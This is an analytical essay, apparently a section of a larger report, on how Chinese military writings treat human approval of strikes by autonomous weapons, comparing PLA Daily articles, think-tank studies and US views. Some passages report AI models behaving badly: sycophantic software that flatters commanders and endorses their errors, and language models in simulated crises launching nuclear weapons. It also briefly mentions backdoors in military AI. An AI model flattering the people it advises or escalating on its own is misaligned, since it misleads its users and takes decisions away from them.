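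The distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction in Chinese policy. According to The Washington Times (2025), one analyst complains that Xi has agreed to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons while PLA writings push for its use at lower levels of command in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. These positions are consistent if the party wants to keep the biggest decisions for itself and have smaller ones carried out quickly.

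The two arguments agree at the extremes and differ in the middle:

| Task | If leaders mainly distrust their officers | If leaders mainly fear independent action |
|---|---|---|
| A missile flies to a runway that planners chose | Automate | Automate |
| A ship's guns fire at incoming missiles in wartime | Automate | Automate |
| A drone hunts any destroyer in a strait in wartime | Automate | Require approval or set tight limits |
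| An armed drone patrols the strait during a standoff | Automate | Require approval |
| Somebody decides whether to go to war | Leaders decide | Leaders decide |

Automated air defences and cruise missiles therefore don't show which argument is right. Neither does the leaders' insistence on deciding about war themselves, since leaders who distrust their officers still have no reason to give up their own power. The useful evidence would come from the third and fourth rows.

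The best test would compare a machine with an officer in the same position. For example, a Chinese destroyer and an armed drone boat might be patrolling the strait when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. A foreign warship then appears that is on neither vessel's target list. If the captain must hold his fire but the drone boat may attack, the leaders trust the machine more than the captain, and Work was right. If both must hold their fire, the party is restricting everyone's initiative. If the captain may attack but the drone boat may not, the party distrusts machines in particular.

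Nobody outside the PLA is likely to see those rules. Kania pointed out in 2020 that observers cannot tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it, and she knew of no Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The nearest substitutes are a tender that specifies what a drone must do when its link fails, or a textbook passage on when a commander who is cut off may act alone. A drone that picks new targets under jamming, in a force whose officers must wait for orders, would be good evidence for Work's argument, while one that continues towards a target its operator has already chosen would fit either argument.

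## What does the PLA's own newspaper say about who decides?

*PLA Daily* publishes many articles about artificial intelligence and command, and for years its contributors have discussed which of a commander's jobs a machine could take over. Those who address final authority nearly always leave it with the commander, but the articles are often vague about whether that means the final say over a campaign plan, a twelve-hour patrol or a single missile. The newspaper also won't publish operational orders, such as those for a destroyer captain who has lost contact with headquarters.

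The newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so its articles show what the PLA is willing to publish, which may differ from what the writers privately think.

### Counting the commander

Lim based his argument about the purges on a count of *PLA Daily* articles. He collected more than 145,000 from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it contained wording such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" or "human-in-the-loop". He did not sort the articles by hand or use an automated classifier.

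| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Link AI to command | No yearly figure | No yearly figure | About 3 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim concludes that the newspaper repeats this message more and more often, and in absolute terms he is right. The message appeared less than once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025.

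But the newspaper was also printing far more about AI. Articles that assert the commander's authority made up 4.7% of all AI articles in 2018 (45 of 967) and 6.1% in 2025 (153 of 2,513). A fairer comparison counts only articles that link AI to command, since an author describing drones that carry food to a mountain outpost has no reason to mention command authority. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of them that asserts the commander's authority barely changed. For example, if there were 300 such articles in 2018 and 900 in 2025, the share would have gone from 15% to 17%.

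The flat share shows that enthusiasm for AI did not crowd out the commander over those seven years. But it gives no sign that the PLA became more worried about machines. The share would also stay flat if writers simply added a customary sentence about the commander whenever they wrote about AI and command.

Lim also compared the terms authors use to defend human command. Operational terms, about commanders, battlefields and the chain of command, outnumbered terms about party leadership by well over 20 to 1. This seems to count against the idea that the party distrusts machines because it can't discipline them, since hardly any authors give that reason. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. Professional duty and party control are not separate in the PLA, and an officer who defends the commander's authority may be protecting his profession from software or from political interference.

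### What a keyword search misses

Lim's most troublesome phrase is "human-in-the-loop". A writer who thinks a human in the loop is too slow has to use the phrase to say so, and the search could then count the article as support. Chinese may make this worse, because the usual terms for in, on and out of the loop (人在回路中, 人在回路上 and 人在回路外) differ only in the last character. A search for the common short form, 人在回路, would find all three. Lim gives his phrases in English but offers the underlying classification on request, so another researcher could check this quickly.

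The search can also overcount or undercount support for human control. It may count an article as a Chinese endorsement when the article only reports that American officers want a human in the loop. It misses an article that says no machine should ever choose whom to kill if none of the listed phrases appear. The search also can't distinguish between kinds of decisions. "The commander decides" may refer to choosing among three plans for crossing a river or to launching a missile.

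Lim says his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and are no substitute for a close reading of each article. Reading a random sample would be an easy way to improve the estimates. If 10 out of 50 articles from 2025 described foreign policy or argued the opposite, the estimate for that year would fall from 153 to about 122. Checking the 45 articles from 2018 in the same way would show whether the growth was real.

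It would help even more to know how many articles favour letting weapons fire without approval, but Lim gives no figure. He writes that the newspaper contains almost no support for AI replacing commanders, but an author could easily oppose that and still want drones to pick their own targets.

### The theory pages in 2023

A smaller study avoids some of these problems because its author read the articles. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in the Japan Ground Self-Defense Force, wanted to know whether Chinese officers were overlooking AI's weaknesses. More than a third of the articles (132) dealt with the military use of AI. Forty discussed decision-making, 27 discussed unmanned weapons, 14 covered operations to influence what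 people think, and 10 covered battlefield awareness.

Most of the contributors who wrote about decision-making wanted it to be faster. They expected AI to predict how a fight would develop, estimate a plan's chance of success and suggest changes to the riskier parts. Some pointed out that current AI cannot completely replace humans, and said it should only help to draft, simulate and improve plans.

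Others went much further and foresaw three phases. In the first, a commander preparing for battle uses a language model trained on many historical cases to learn about similar wars. In the second, the commander gives general guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the entire operational plan. In the third, AI takes part from planning through combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

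They thought AI was likely to reach the third phase. AI had beaten 90% of candidates on the American bar exam and 99% on a biology olympiad, so they reasoned that it might also surpass most commanders. They also drew an analogy with the game of Go. The program AlphaGo learned from human games and beat human players, then AlphaZero beat AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself. Similarly, they argued, an AI could learn to fight without studying human wars, and eventually only another AI could defeat it.

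Neither argument is convincing. An exam question has a known answer, and the examiner doesn't use decoys to hide it. Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so a program can play millions of realistic games against itself. Nobody has a simulator that reproduces a war that well. Other contributors to *PLA Daily* made related objections, noting that reconnaissance data arrives unlabelled, that enemies mix false data with true, and that learning fast enough to keep up with a battle might require quantum computers.

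The contributors also discussed the dangers at length. They wrote that an unmanned weapon could act against its operator's intentions, malfunction because of biased training data, or accidentally fire the first shot of a war. Military operations could also move faster than political leaders can decide, causing a crisis to escalate beyond their control. Some wanted a human in the loop because they feared that a system with no morality or empathy might kill innocent people indiscriminately. One warned against completely separating a weapon from human control.

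Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's problems but is pursuing it despite the risks, because it hopes to fight a new kind of war under rules it sets itself. His study is good evidence that Chinese officers have thought about what can go wrong. But he mostly reports that "some" or "many" articles take a position, so it is hard to tell whether three authors or thirty expected machines to dominate decisions.

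Some of the reasons for keeping humans in charge could also stop applying as machines improve. Certain authors limited their claim to current computer technology and expected humans to remain supreme on the battlefield only for the foreseeable future. Much of what the newspaper prints about AI's weaknesses also concerns problems that better technology could solve. Lim counted about 340 articles that link AI to the quality or management of its data, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. One warning is that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Better data could fix that, but it wouldn't give a machine a conscience or make it answerable for a death.

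The worry about performance remains. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a November PLA Daily article on uncertainty in command, opens by saying that AI has made the battlefield more transparent but has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain instead of removing it from command.

Another common statement, that people rather than machines decide wars, can come from a much older tradition than the debate over autonomous weapons. This is the Maoist doctrine of "people's war", which means fighting with mass popular support. An essay on the doctrine in PLA Daily (2023), published on 30 March, states that the main factor in winning or losing a war is people, not things (决定战争胜负的主要因素是人而不是物). The sentence opens a passage about relying on the masses and mobilising them, so "people" here means the Chinese public, not operators approving drone strikes.

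A June 2022 issue of *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarises a *PLA Daily* article saying Xi has determined that humans, not machines, are the decisive factor. A force could believe this and still send out drones that choose their own targets, since humans would have designed the drones, planned the operation and raised the troops' morale.

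### "Human on the loop" as the trend

The 2022 article "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems" deals much more directly with approval. According to Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022), in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, the article argued that technology would push armed forces towards commanding autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and that keeping a human in the loop was an intermediate stage.

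A PLA drone that followed this model would not need approval to attack, so of these *PLA Daily* articles, this one most strongly supports the American officials' suspicion. Yet someone searching for "human-in-the-loop" could count an article like this as support for the commander's authority.

The author was describing a trend among armed forces in general, though, and a forecast isn't necessarily a recommendation. The two are hard to separate in a press with a Marxist view of history. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on the direction of military AI, begins with a quotation from Friedrich Engels. Engels wrote that once armies use a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against the commander's will. He was referring to commanders' reluctance to change their methods, not to machines disobeying orders. An author who thinks this way can describe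 the end of human approval as the direction of history without saying whether the PLA should welcome it.

Kerrigan and her co-authors also summarise an article from the same period, "Pay Attention to the Role of Humans in Unmanned Operations", by a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy. The researcher argued that humans would remain integral to developing the technology and to planning and carrying out unmanned operations. This can be consistent with the article on the trend, although it sounds more cautious. An engineer could train a drone to recognise destroyers, a staff officer could choose the strait and a sailor could watch the screen without any of them having to approve a strike.

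According to Lim, the newspaper usually presents the progression from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop as one in which commanders delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. This closely matches having a human on the loop. "The commander retains final authority" could therefore mean either that a weapon needs permission to attack or that someone can call the attack off.

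### "Humans plan and AI executes"

On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article on why AI cannot replace human decision-makers. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, attributes the warning to "China's military" and describes the article's model as one "the PLA said it preferred". Reporters similarly turned Robert Work's hypothesis into a prediction. One article in an official newspaper is evidence that a view is acceptable, but it doesn't establish a policy.

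The argument is mostly about judgement. A commander can respond to surprises and exploit an enemy's weakness, while AI works within the limits of its algorithms and is rarely original. AI also cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. The author therefore wanted machines to analyse data and suggest actions, and humans to make the final decisions, partly to protect against errors that nobody can trace inside an opaque model. The slogan for this division of labour was "humans plan and AI executes".

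The slogan is clear enough as a description of staff work. The software compares three routes for an attack, the commander picks one, and the software works out the timetable. The slogan is much less clear for weapons. A missile that flies to a runway that planners picked is executing a human plan, but so is a drone with orders to sink any enemy destroyer in a strait. The slogan covers both cases, and the second is the one that worries Western officials.

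The author wanted to keep some human oversight but didn't specify how much. The most concrete example is missile defence, where the article says even advanced autonomous systems typically rely on human operators for final decisions so that somebody is accountable. Taken literally, this requires a human in the loop even on a ship with eighteen seconds to stop a missile. Perhaps the author was thinking of slower threats, or counted the captain's decision to switch the system on as the final decision, in which case no human would have to approve the individual shots.

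### Who may fire?

Three weeks later, on 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* gave a full page to "AGI带来的战争思考", or "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI". The editors described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as intelligence on a par with a human's. Both authors, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, taught at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains its most senior commanders. Hu had been a major general and had led the design of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

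Rong and Hu asked directly whether a force could give an AGI the authority to fire, and they saw a drawback either way. An AGI weapon would deter an enemy much less if humans kept that authority, but machines would decide who lives and dies if humans gave it up.

They made the point about deterrence only briefly, but one can fill in the reasoning. Suppose a country wants to discourage an invasion with a fleet of armed drones. An invader may hope to kill the people who approve the strikes, jam their radios or frighten them into hesitating. None of this would stop drones that need no approval, so the threat is more credible. Unlike the usual argument about speed, this one would apply even if the humans had an hour to decide.

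The authors gave several reasons not to accept this bargain. The side with AGI may become overconfident and gamble on an attack. If attacking is much easier than defending, each side may conclude that its best defence is to strike first. They also cited an experiment in which language models playing national leaders in a simulated crisis sometimes launched nuclear weapons, even when they started from a neutral position.

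They did not directly say who should have the authority to fire. They later wrote that AI must remain under human control and could not be entirely free of human oversight, which seems to rule out weapons that nobody can stop. But when they asked about autonomous weapons, they offered only two options, a human in the loop with full oversight or a human out of the loop with complete autonomy. They omitted the human on the loop, which the 2022 author had called the trend and which would satisfy a general demand for oversight.

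Two well-placed officers were able to ask the question in the official newspaper, which suggests the PLA still regarded it as open in early 2025. They would have had little reason to call for deep reflection on a matter that an order had already settled, unless the order was secret or they wanted it changed.

### Software that agrees with the commander

By 2026, contributors to *PLA Daily* were also questioning the value of a commander's decision if the software tells him what he wants to hear. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports on a 9 June article about AI models that cater to their users' preferences and sometimes endorse obvious errors. The article attributes this behavior to how developers train the models, including their use of human feedback. People tend to reward answers they like, so this training can teach a model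 to favor agreement over accuracy.

For example, a brigade commander may be convinced that the enemy will land on a northern beach, although nine intelligence reports point south and only six point north. He asks the software to review the evidence, and it opens with the six reports, treats the other nine as probable deception and praises his judgement. He moves his troops north. He made the final decision and will bear responsibility for it, as the newspaper has always demanded, but the software gave him no chance to find out that he was wrong.

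According to the June article, such flattery could make commanders ignore alternatives and increase the risk of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. Sputnik Arabic's *الجيش الصيني يحذر من خطر كارثي للذكاء الاصطناعي في العمليات العسكرية* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the same coverage, lists the proposed remedies. On sensitive tasks, the software should display its basic assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, alternative scenarios and the level of risk. Humans should review its output, and different models should check one another. A human should still make the final decision, but only after training in how to question the software.

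These measures are sensible, but models trained on similar data may share a bias toward the commander's views, and a crew under attack doesn't have time to read the contrary evidence. The article mainly concerned the use of generative AI in headquarters for command and control, intelligence assessment and wargames. It dealt more with the quality of human decisions than with which weapons should require one.

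Three weeks earlier, *PLA Daily* had printed nearly the opposite complaint. Tiền Phong, a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that an article of 18 May criticised some units for trusting their new systems too little, with some storing equipment away like treasure instead of using it. Both complaints can be true, since a general may trust a chatbot too much while a sergeant refuses to launch a drone he has never practised with. But they have different implications for human approval of strikes. An officer who hears that his unit lacks confidence in unmanned systems may be slower to stop one that is about to strike.

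### Responsibility without approval

The most consistent idea in these articles is that a human commander bears final responsibility. Lim found it in articles from both 2018 and 2025, and the New Year's Eve and June articles both kept final decisions in human hands. Even the author who expected a human on the loop kept that person in a position to supervise. The three-phase account that Takagi cites comes closest to an exception because it predicted that AI would dominate decisions, but a commander could be responsible for those too.

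The difficulty is that a commander can be responsible for a strike he never approved. Suppose a captain launches a drone at dawn with orders to hunt destroyers in a strait for twelve hours. At three in the afternoon it sinks one while the captain is asleep. He chose the area, the time and the type of target, and a court martial could punish him if the ship turns out to be a ferry. The drone still selected and attacked the ship without asking anyone. The newspaper's main formulas differ in how much of this they would permit:

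| Position in *PLA Daily* | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human commander can bear responsibility for war | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Humans plan and AI executes, with some oversight | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Commanders delegate limited autonomy but can intervene | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Operators make the final decision on each missile-defence shot | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |

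The statement that appears most consistently also rules out the least. Only one position would require approval for every shot, and it depends on a strict reading of one example in one article. Even there, the author was describing what such systems typically do.

Colville reports in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that researchers from an unnamed department of the commission's Joint Staff asked in a journal article whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for civilian deaths or war crimes. If the PLA had a rule that a named officer must approve every strike, the operator would at least be an obvious person to consider first.

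Lim and Takagi both describe at length how *PLA Daily*'s contributors divide work between commanders and machines, but neither reports a rule for what a weapon should do when it finds a target and cannot reach its operator. It could hold fire, return to base or attack, and an author who wanted to require approval for each attack would have to say which.

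## What do Chinese military researchers and textbooks say about machines acting alone?

Journal authors write for other specialists and have more room for detail than newspaper columnists, so they should be better able to explain what a drone ought to do when it finds a target and can't reach its operator. Most of them want people to run the war but expect people to have much less say over individual shots, and none in some kinds of fighting.

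### People at headquarters, machines at the front

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for CNA (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), reviewed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020. Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command. They were firmest about the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to fight, for what purpose and when to stop. At the tactical level, where individual units and weapons fight, they expected people to have only limited control over the machines but disagreed about how much. A minority expected machines to replace humans completely.

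The majority view in Chinese military writings doesn't require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each shot. Under that view, if China's leaders ordered a blockade, armed drone boats could enforce it for a week while humans remained in command but approved none of the shots.

Dividing the work this way makes technical sense because software learns best from many similar examples with quick feedback. A navy's radars pick up thousands of contacts, and someone can usually find out later what each one was. But a country decides whether to go to war perhaps once in a generation, and for different reasons each time, so software has very little to learn from.

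*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), RAND's review of more recent Chinese writing, describes a different technical limit. The Chinese researchers it covers consider existing AI well suited to finding and classifying possible targets, but say many tactical decisions require an understanding of cause, risk and ethics that AI lacks. They accept that some targeting decisions are clear enough for machines. By this reasoning, a machine might be fit to recognise a destroyer but not to judge whether to sink it, even though both tasks are tactical.

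Some Chinese writers draw on Marxism and Mao to defend human command. In *On Protracted War* (1938), Mao called weapons an important factor in war but said that people decide its outcome. He thought only humans have a "conscious dynamic role", meaning they form ideas and act on them to change the world. For a Marxist, even a clever machine is a product of human labour, and a drone that sinks a ship is a tool through which people act.

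This is a respectable argument against replacing commanders, but it could also excuse autonomous weapons. If a drone can't be an actor, its choice of target isn't really a decision, so a Marxist has no grounds to object. The other side can also draw on Marxism, since Engels says in the passage *PLA Daily* quoted that technology changes war against the commander's will. An officer can therefore justify either position in approved language, so that language is a poor guide to what he would recommend.

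The case for expecting machines to take over rests mostly on numbers and speed. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who expect unmanned systems to become as numerous as crewed ones. The researchers also expect groups of these machines to increasingly be the "main actors" in warfare as they become more autonomous. The same argument can be applied to commanders. If two swarms finish their fight in forty seconds, the officer who decides where to send the next swarm becomes the slowest part of the force, and someone will propose automating that job too. Each step is plausible, but the argument assumes that the machines work, which many Chinese engineers doubt.

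Other analysts describe a position between the two camps. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, found that PLA writers expect joint decision-making by humans and machines to become the norm, with AI and human officers complementing each other. This doesn't settle whether the AI could fire over an officer's objection.

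None of the 52 articles is binding. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, noted that the PLA had not yet adopted even a definition of intelligentization and described the theorists' writings as "not authoritative". The articles also predate ChatGPT, so writers who wanted humans in charge because AI was too limited may have since changed their minds.

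### Fights that nobody has time to supervise

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a civilian body, gives one of the clearest lists of cases in which machines would act without human approval. The list is in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), published in English as a discussion paper for the Stanley Center, an American foundation. In cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, the association writes, humans "can only rely on intelligent weapon systems for autonomous confrontation". Once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, it expects "flash wars" in which autonomous fighting between machines "might be the only way out".

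These cases are less alike than the list suggests. In cyberspace, a hostile program can copy itself across a network in seconds, so the defender's software has to cut off infected computers without waiting for human approval. In electronic warfare, a radar may change frequency many times a second, and a jammer has to follow it too quickly for a person to approve each change. Neither kind of decision normally kills anyone, though a cyberattack can shut down a hospital, and jamming can blind a ship just before a missile arrives. Someone can therefore accept software choosing a jammer's frequency and still be horrified by a drone choosing whom to kill.

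Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are lethal, but they mainly create time pressure for the defender, who would have eighteen seconds or less to respond, as any navy would. The attacker can choose the target before launch. According to Kania, Chinese technical papers discuss using neural networks to guide hypersonic glide vehicles. Such a network could adjust a missile's course many times a second without choosing its target.

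Swarms are the most difficult case, and Chinese researchers are working on them intensively. Wang and colleagues found papers on planning a swarm's route, keeping its formation and dividing tasks among its drones, for missions that included air combat and strikes on several targets at once. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one operator at the National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones in tests. RAND's researchers conclude that the PLA expects swarms to fight other swarms regularly, and that swarms must therefore coordinate without continuous human oversight.

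But dividing up targets is different from choosing them. Suppose the operator picks out the six ships of a flotilla, and the swarm works out which drones should attack which ship, then changes the plan as the enemy shoots some of them down. By the Pentagon's definitions, the operator has selected the targets. If the swarm finds a seventh ship and adds it to the targets, the machine has selected that one. The same algorithm can divide 200 drones among six ships or seven, so a paper about it may not show whether a person or the machine is supposed to choose the targets.

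Chinese officers are often just as unclear when they describe how they would like to fight. Wang and colleagues quote two writers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA that faces Taiwan, who would issue a list of targets in real time instead of assigning weapons to targets in advance. Software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and "autonomously" complete the kill chain, much as a delivery app matches orders with drivers. The quoted passage could mean that a commander approves each entry on the list, which would keep a human in the loop even though software chose the missile. It could also mean that sensors fill in the list automatically, in which case there may be no human in the loop.

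Major General Zeng Haiqing writes that groups of cheap drones could divide tasks among themselves according to "operational objectives" and make mass attacks. People would presumably set those objectives. Zeng serves in the military district of Henan, an inland province. Such districts mainly handle recruitment and mobilisation, so he is unlikely ever to command a swarm, but his enthusiasm is evidence of what a general can publish.

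The arms control association also wants to keep people involved. It writes that soldiers remain "the ultimate decision makers" about when to enter and leave the chain of operations and when to intervene, and that the biggest challenge is making sure humans can take over at any time, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. This is hard to reconcile with flash wars, because being able to take over helps little in a fight that ends before anyone understands it. The association doesn't resolve the conflict, and its questions for future discussion include how to guarantee human control and whether a commander should be asked to activate a machine because it reacts faster.

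The argument about flash wars has also been made outside China. The association's note on swarms cites a Chinese defence newspaper and "Flash Wars", a 2018 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The association's paper is useful evidence of what Chinese arms control experts were willing to tell foreigners in 2019, but much weaker evidence about the PLA, which didn't write it.

### A dictionary entry and a textbook

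As early as 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI "to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically", in Kania's translation. According to the entry, such weapons often contain systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out missions.

This comes close to what Directive 3000.09 calls an autonomous weapon, but the American definition depends on whether a human still has to act, while the Chinese one depends on the technology and mentions no operator. A missile that uses AI to chase a ship its crew has selected might count as an AI weapon in China but only as semi-autonomous in the United States. A simple device with no AI that fires at anything warm would be autonomous by the American definition but wouldn't be an AI weapon by the Chinese one. It also isn't obvious whose decisions the "decision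 assistance systems" would assist if the weapon does everything automatically.

Kania also notes that Chinese military scientists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than about "autonomous weapons". They may be more interested in how intelligent a weapon is than in whether anyone supervises it. Counting every Chinese article on "intelligentized weapons" as an article on killing without human approval would therefore overstate how many articles discuss such killing.

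An official dictionary standardises vocabulary, so the entry shows that the PLA had thought of such a weapon by 2011, but not that it wanted to use one. The entry also predates the boom in systems that learn to recognise images from examples. Its "knowledge base" sounds like an earlier kind of AI, in which programmers wrote down experts' rules for a computer to follow.

The *Science of Military Strategy* matters more because officers study it. The PLA's National Defense University released the current edition in August 2020. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook that teaches senior officers how to plan and conduct wars at the strategic level, and says it has new details on the concepts of intelligentization, among other subjects.

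Even the book's American translators seem unsure how much weight to give it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force, calls the 2020 edition a "capstone document" on current Chinese strategy in its translation series, *In Their Own Words*. But in *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, a comparison of the 2017 and 2020 editions, the institute cautions that the textbook is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. Both assessments can be true, since a textbook can be required reading even if its effect on students is unknown.

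Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, writes that the textbook treats cooperation between humans and machines as the way to decide faster and better than an enemy, and intelligentization as inseparable from the party's absolute leadership of the armed forces. He adds that the book acknowledges commanders' need for flexibility but presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions rather than to delegate authority.

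If Mayer is right, the textbook is closer to the analysts who think the party wants tight control over machines than to the writers who would leave tactics to machines. But the evidence is weak. Mayer is a doctoral student in business administration, and for the sentence about centralised decisions he cites another scholar rather than quoting the textbook. He also writes that the PLA has fewer ethical limits than democracies, which is the claim in dispute.

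The translation is also a reason for caution, because the institute produced it with software and warns of errors. Anyone who uses the book as evidence about human approval should check the relevant passage in Chinese. A strategy textbook may not have such a passage, since its readers are learning to plan wars and don't need the rules for a single missile.

### What engineers do about AI they don't trust

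American descriptions of the PLA often leave out how sceptical its own researchers can be. Bresnick concentrated on the 59 of his 130 articles that discussed obstacles to military AI. In these, many researchers doubted that current AI was trustworthy enough to use in war. They complained that nobody can explain a neural network's output, that an enemy can deceive AI with doctored inputs, and that AI can't make value judgements or tell combatants from civilians. They worried that it might kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a war.

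The other complaints were more mundane. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. The PLA also lacks combat data, and exercises are a poor substitute. Authors complained about weak sensors, networks that an enemy might hack and a lack of common technical standards. They also said that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

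These articles don't show what share of Chinese experts distrust AI, because Bresnick selected the 59 for discussing problems. PLA personnel wrote only 20 of them. Another 16 came from the defence industry, 12 from civilian universities, and the rest from authors with other or unknown backgrounds. Some authors also had a stake in the problem they described. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance concluded that Chinese sensors were inferior and recommended that the government fund companies that develop better ones.

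The Chinese writers Bresnick studied mostly responded to their distrust of AI by proposing ways to improve it, rather than by recommending that a person approve every strike. They proposed methods that learn from small samples, simulated data to fill gaps, stronger cyber defences, more sensors and tougher tests. At least one explicitly advised caution in applying military AI, and another wanted restrictions because humans might not be able to control it. Some wanted to combine the software with human knowledge, though mainly to make up for missing data. Most of these remedies would make weapons more trustworthy, which would give a military less reason to supervise them.

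Chinese military researchers described how jamming cuts the link between a drone and its ground station, and how hard it is to communicate over long distances underwater. Many wanted better networks, using 5G, radios that avoid interference, or drones that rearrange their connections when the enemy destroys one of them. But some argued for giving the machines more autonomy so that they would need the link less.

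The choice between these repairs greatly affects human control. Suppose each of 100 drones finds one possible target. The software is right about 80 of them, but jamming lets only 30 requests for approval through. If the operator catches every mistake in the requests he receives, a force that requires approval will hit about 24 enemy targets. A force that doesn't require approval will hit all 80 enemy targets, but also the 20 targets the software misidentified.

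| | With approval: enemy targets hit | Without approval: enemy targets hit | Without approval: wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 24 | 80 | 20 |
| Better software, right 90% of the time | 27 | 90 | 10 |
| Better links, 90 requests get through | 72 | 80 | 20 |

These figures are invented, and real operators make mistakes too. But in this example, better software alone makes unsupervised drones more tempting, because they hit more targets and make fewer mistakes while supervised drones still wait for an operator's answer. With better links, requiring approval loses only eight hits out of 80. A PLA that spent its money on links would therefore be less worrying than one that spent it all on target recognition. Chinese researchers recommend both. The pressure towards autonomy is strongest underwater, where a good link may be physically impossible.

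The obstacles had changed little by the time of RAND's review of more than 100 articles, published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers. The writers still named scarce data and inadequate algorithms. They also worried that military decision-makers don't understand AI, that an enemy could exploit hidden backdoors, and that software could trap commanders in "information cocoons", where they see only what fits their existing views. Educating commanders would at least improve human judgement, but commanders who understand AI better might reasonably decide to use more of it.

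Wang and colleagues found little in this literature about escalation or AI acting out of control. That seems to contradict Bresnick, who found that most of the scholars he cites thought emerging technologies could threaten strategic stability, for instance by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. It would be worrying if Chinese researchers had stopped thinking about accidental war just as their AI became much better.

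The way each team found its articles may explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for articles on AI that also mentioned weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and people who write about strategic stability usually worry about it. RAND took its articles from journals connected with the PLA, and many of those it cites are technical papers on subjects such as drone formations or radar jamming. An engineer explaining how drones avoid collisions has no reason to discuss a nuclear crisis. In 2023, contributors to *PLA Daily* did worry about a machine firing the first shot. It's still possible that the PLA has become less cautious, or that editors now discourage the subject. Repeating Bresnick's search on articles from 2024 and 2025 would be a good way to check.

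The engineers' silence matters because tactical software can have strategic consequences. Wang and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University on predicting an unmanned system's intent, for example whether a drone is scouting, about to attack or only a decoy. In wartime, this helps an air-defense battery avoid wasting missiles. But suppose that during a standoff the software labels an American reconnaissance drone an attacker, and a Chinese ship automatically shoots it down. The ship would have fired without giving Chinese leaders the chance to judge whether the Americans were attacking, which they would certainly have wanted to do themselves. Writers who leave strategy to people and tactics to machines need a rule for such cases. One option is to require human approval during a crisis and relax the rule once a war has begun.

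### Do American officers draw the same line?

American military views are broadly similar. When Robert Work promised in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, he made an exception for cyber and electronic warfare, the same two areas in which the Chinese arms control association thought humans had no choice. In 2020, RAND advised the US Air Force to keep a human in the loop of most lethal weapons but have full autonomy available for some tactical situations. Many of the Chinese writers in the majority could have endorsed that advice. Bresnick found that Chinese doubts about whether AI can be trusted were largely in line with the Pentagon's.

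Some Americans also sound like the minority of Chinese writers. A Chinese researcher reviewing American writing in the same way would find Frank Kendall's warning that a force with a human in the loop will lose. Kendall was secretary of the Air Force when he said it, and much more senior than most of the people whose articles Western analysts cite as evidence of Chinese intentions.

But this compares a few prominent Americans with hundreds of Chinese articles. CNA, CSET and RAND reviewed only Chinese texts, and Bresnick says he made no systematic comparison. To find out whether Chinese officers are more willing to leave tactics to machines, researchers would have to review American military journal articles from the same years, using the same questions for both countries. The most useful question would be whether each author accepts a lethal strike that no person has approved, and in what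 circumstances.

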